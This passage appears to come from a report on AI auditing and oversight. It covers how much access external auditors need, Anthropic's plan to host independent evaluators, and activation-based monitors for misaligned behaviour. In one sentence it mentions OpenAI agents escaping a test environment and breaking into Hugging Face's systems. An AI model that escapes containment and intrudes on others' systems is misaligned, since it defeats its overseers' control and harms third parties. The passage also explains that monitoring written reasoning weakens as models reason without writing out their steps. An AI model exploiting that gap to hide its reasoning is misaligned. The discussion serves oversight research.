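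They also describe the investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report.

Auditors need different access for different tasks. In another of the paper's experiments, auditors estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups. More queries helped much more than access to its internal layers, because the outputs already contained the relevant information. In a third experiment, the auditor had to detect a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The reported predictions alone gave an AUC of about 0.50, and access to internal layers raised it. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should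 specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host independent evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. This would not change the access ordinary customers have.

Providers can already read the activations of their own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic considers this increasingly urgent because monitoring a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as models solve more problems without writing out the steps. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

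Anthropic's production monitors build on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. The work targets misaligned behavior, such as unauthorized cyberattacks and attempts to hide them, rather than ordinary factual mistakes. A provider could run a hallucination probe in a similar way and mark doubtful names and dates in the text it returns. Customers would benefit from the model's activations without seeing them, but they would have to rely on the provider to choose the cutoff for a warning and report how often the warnings are wrong.
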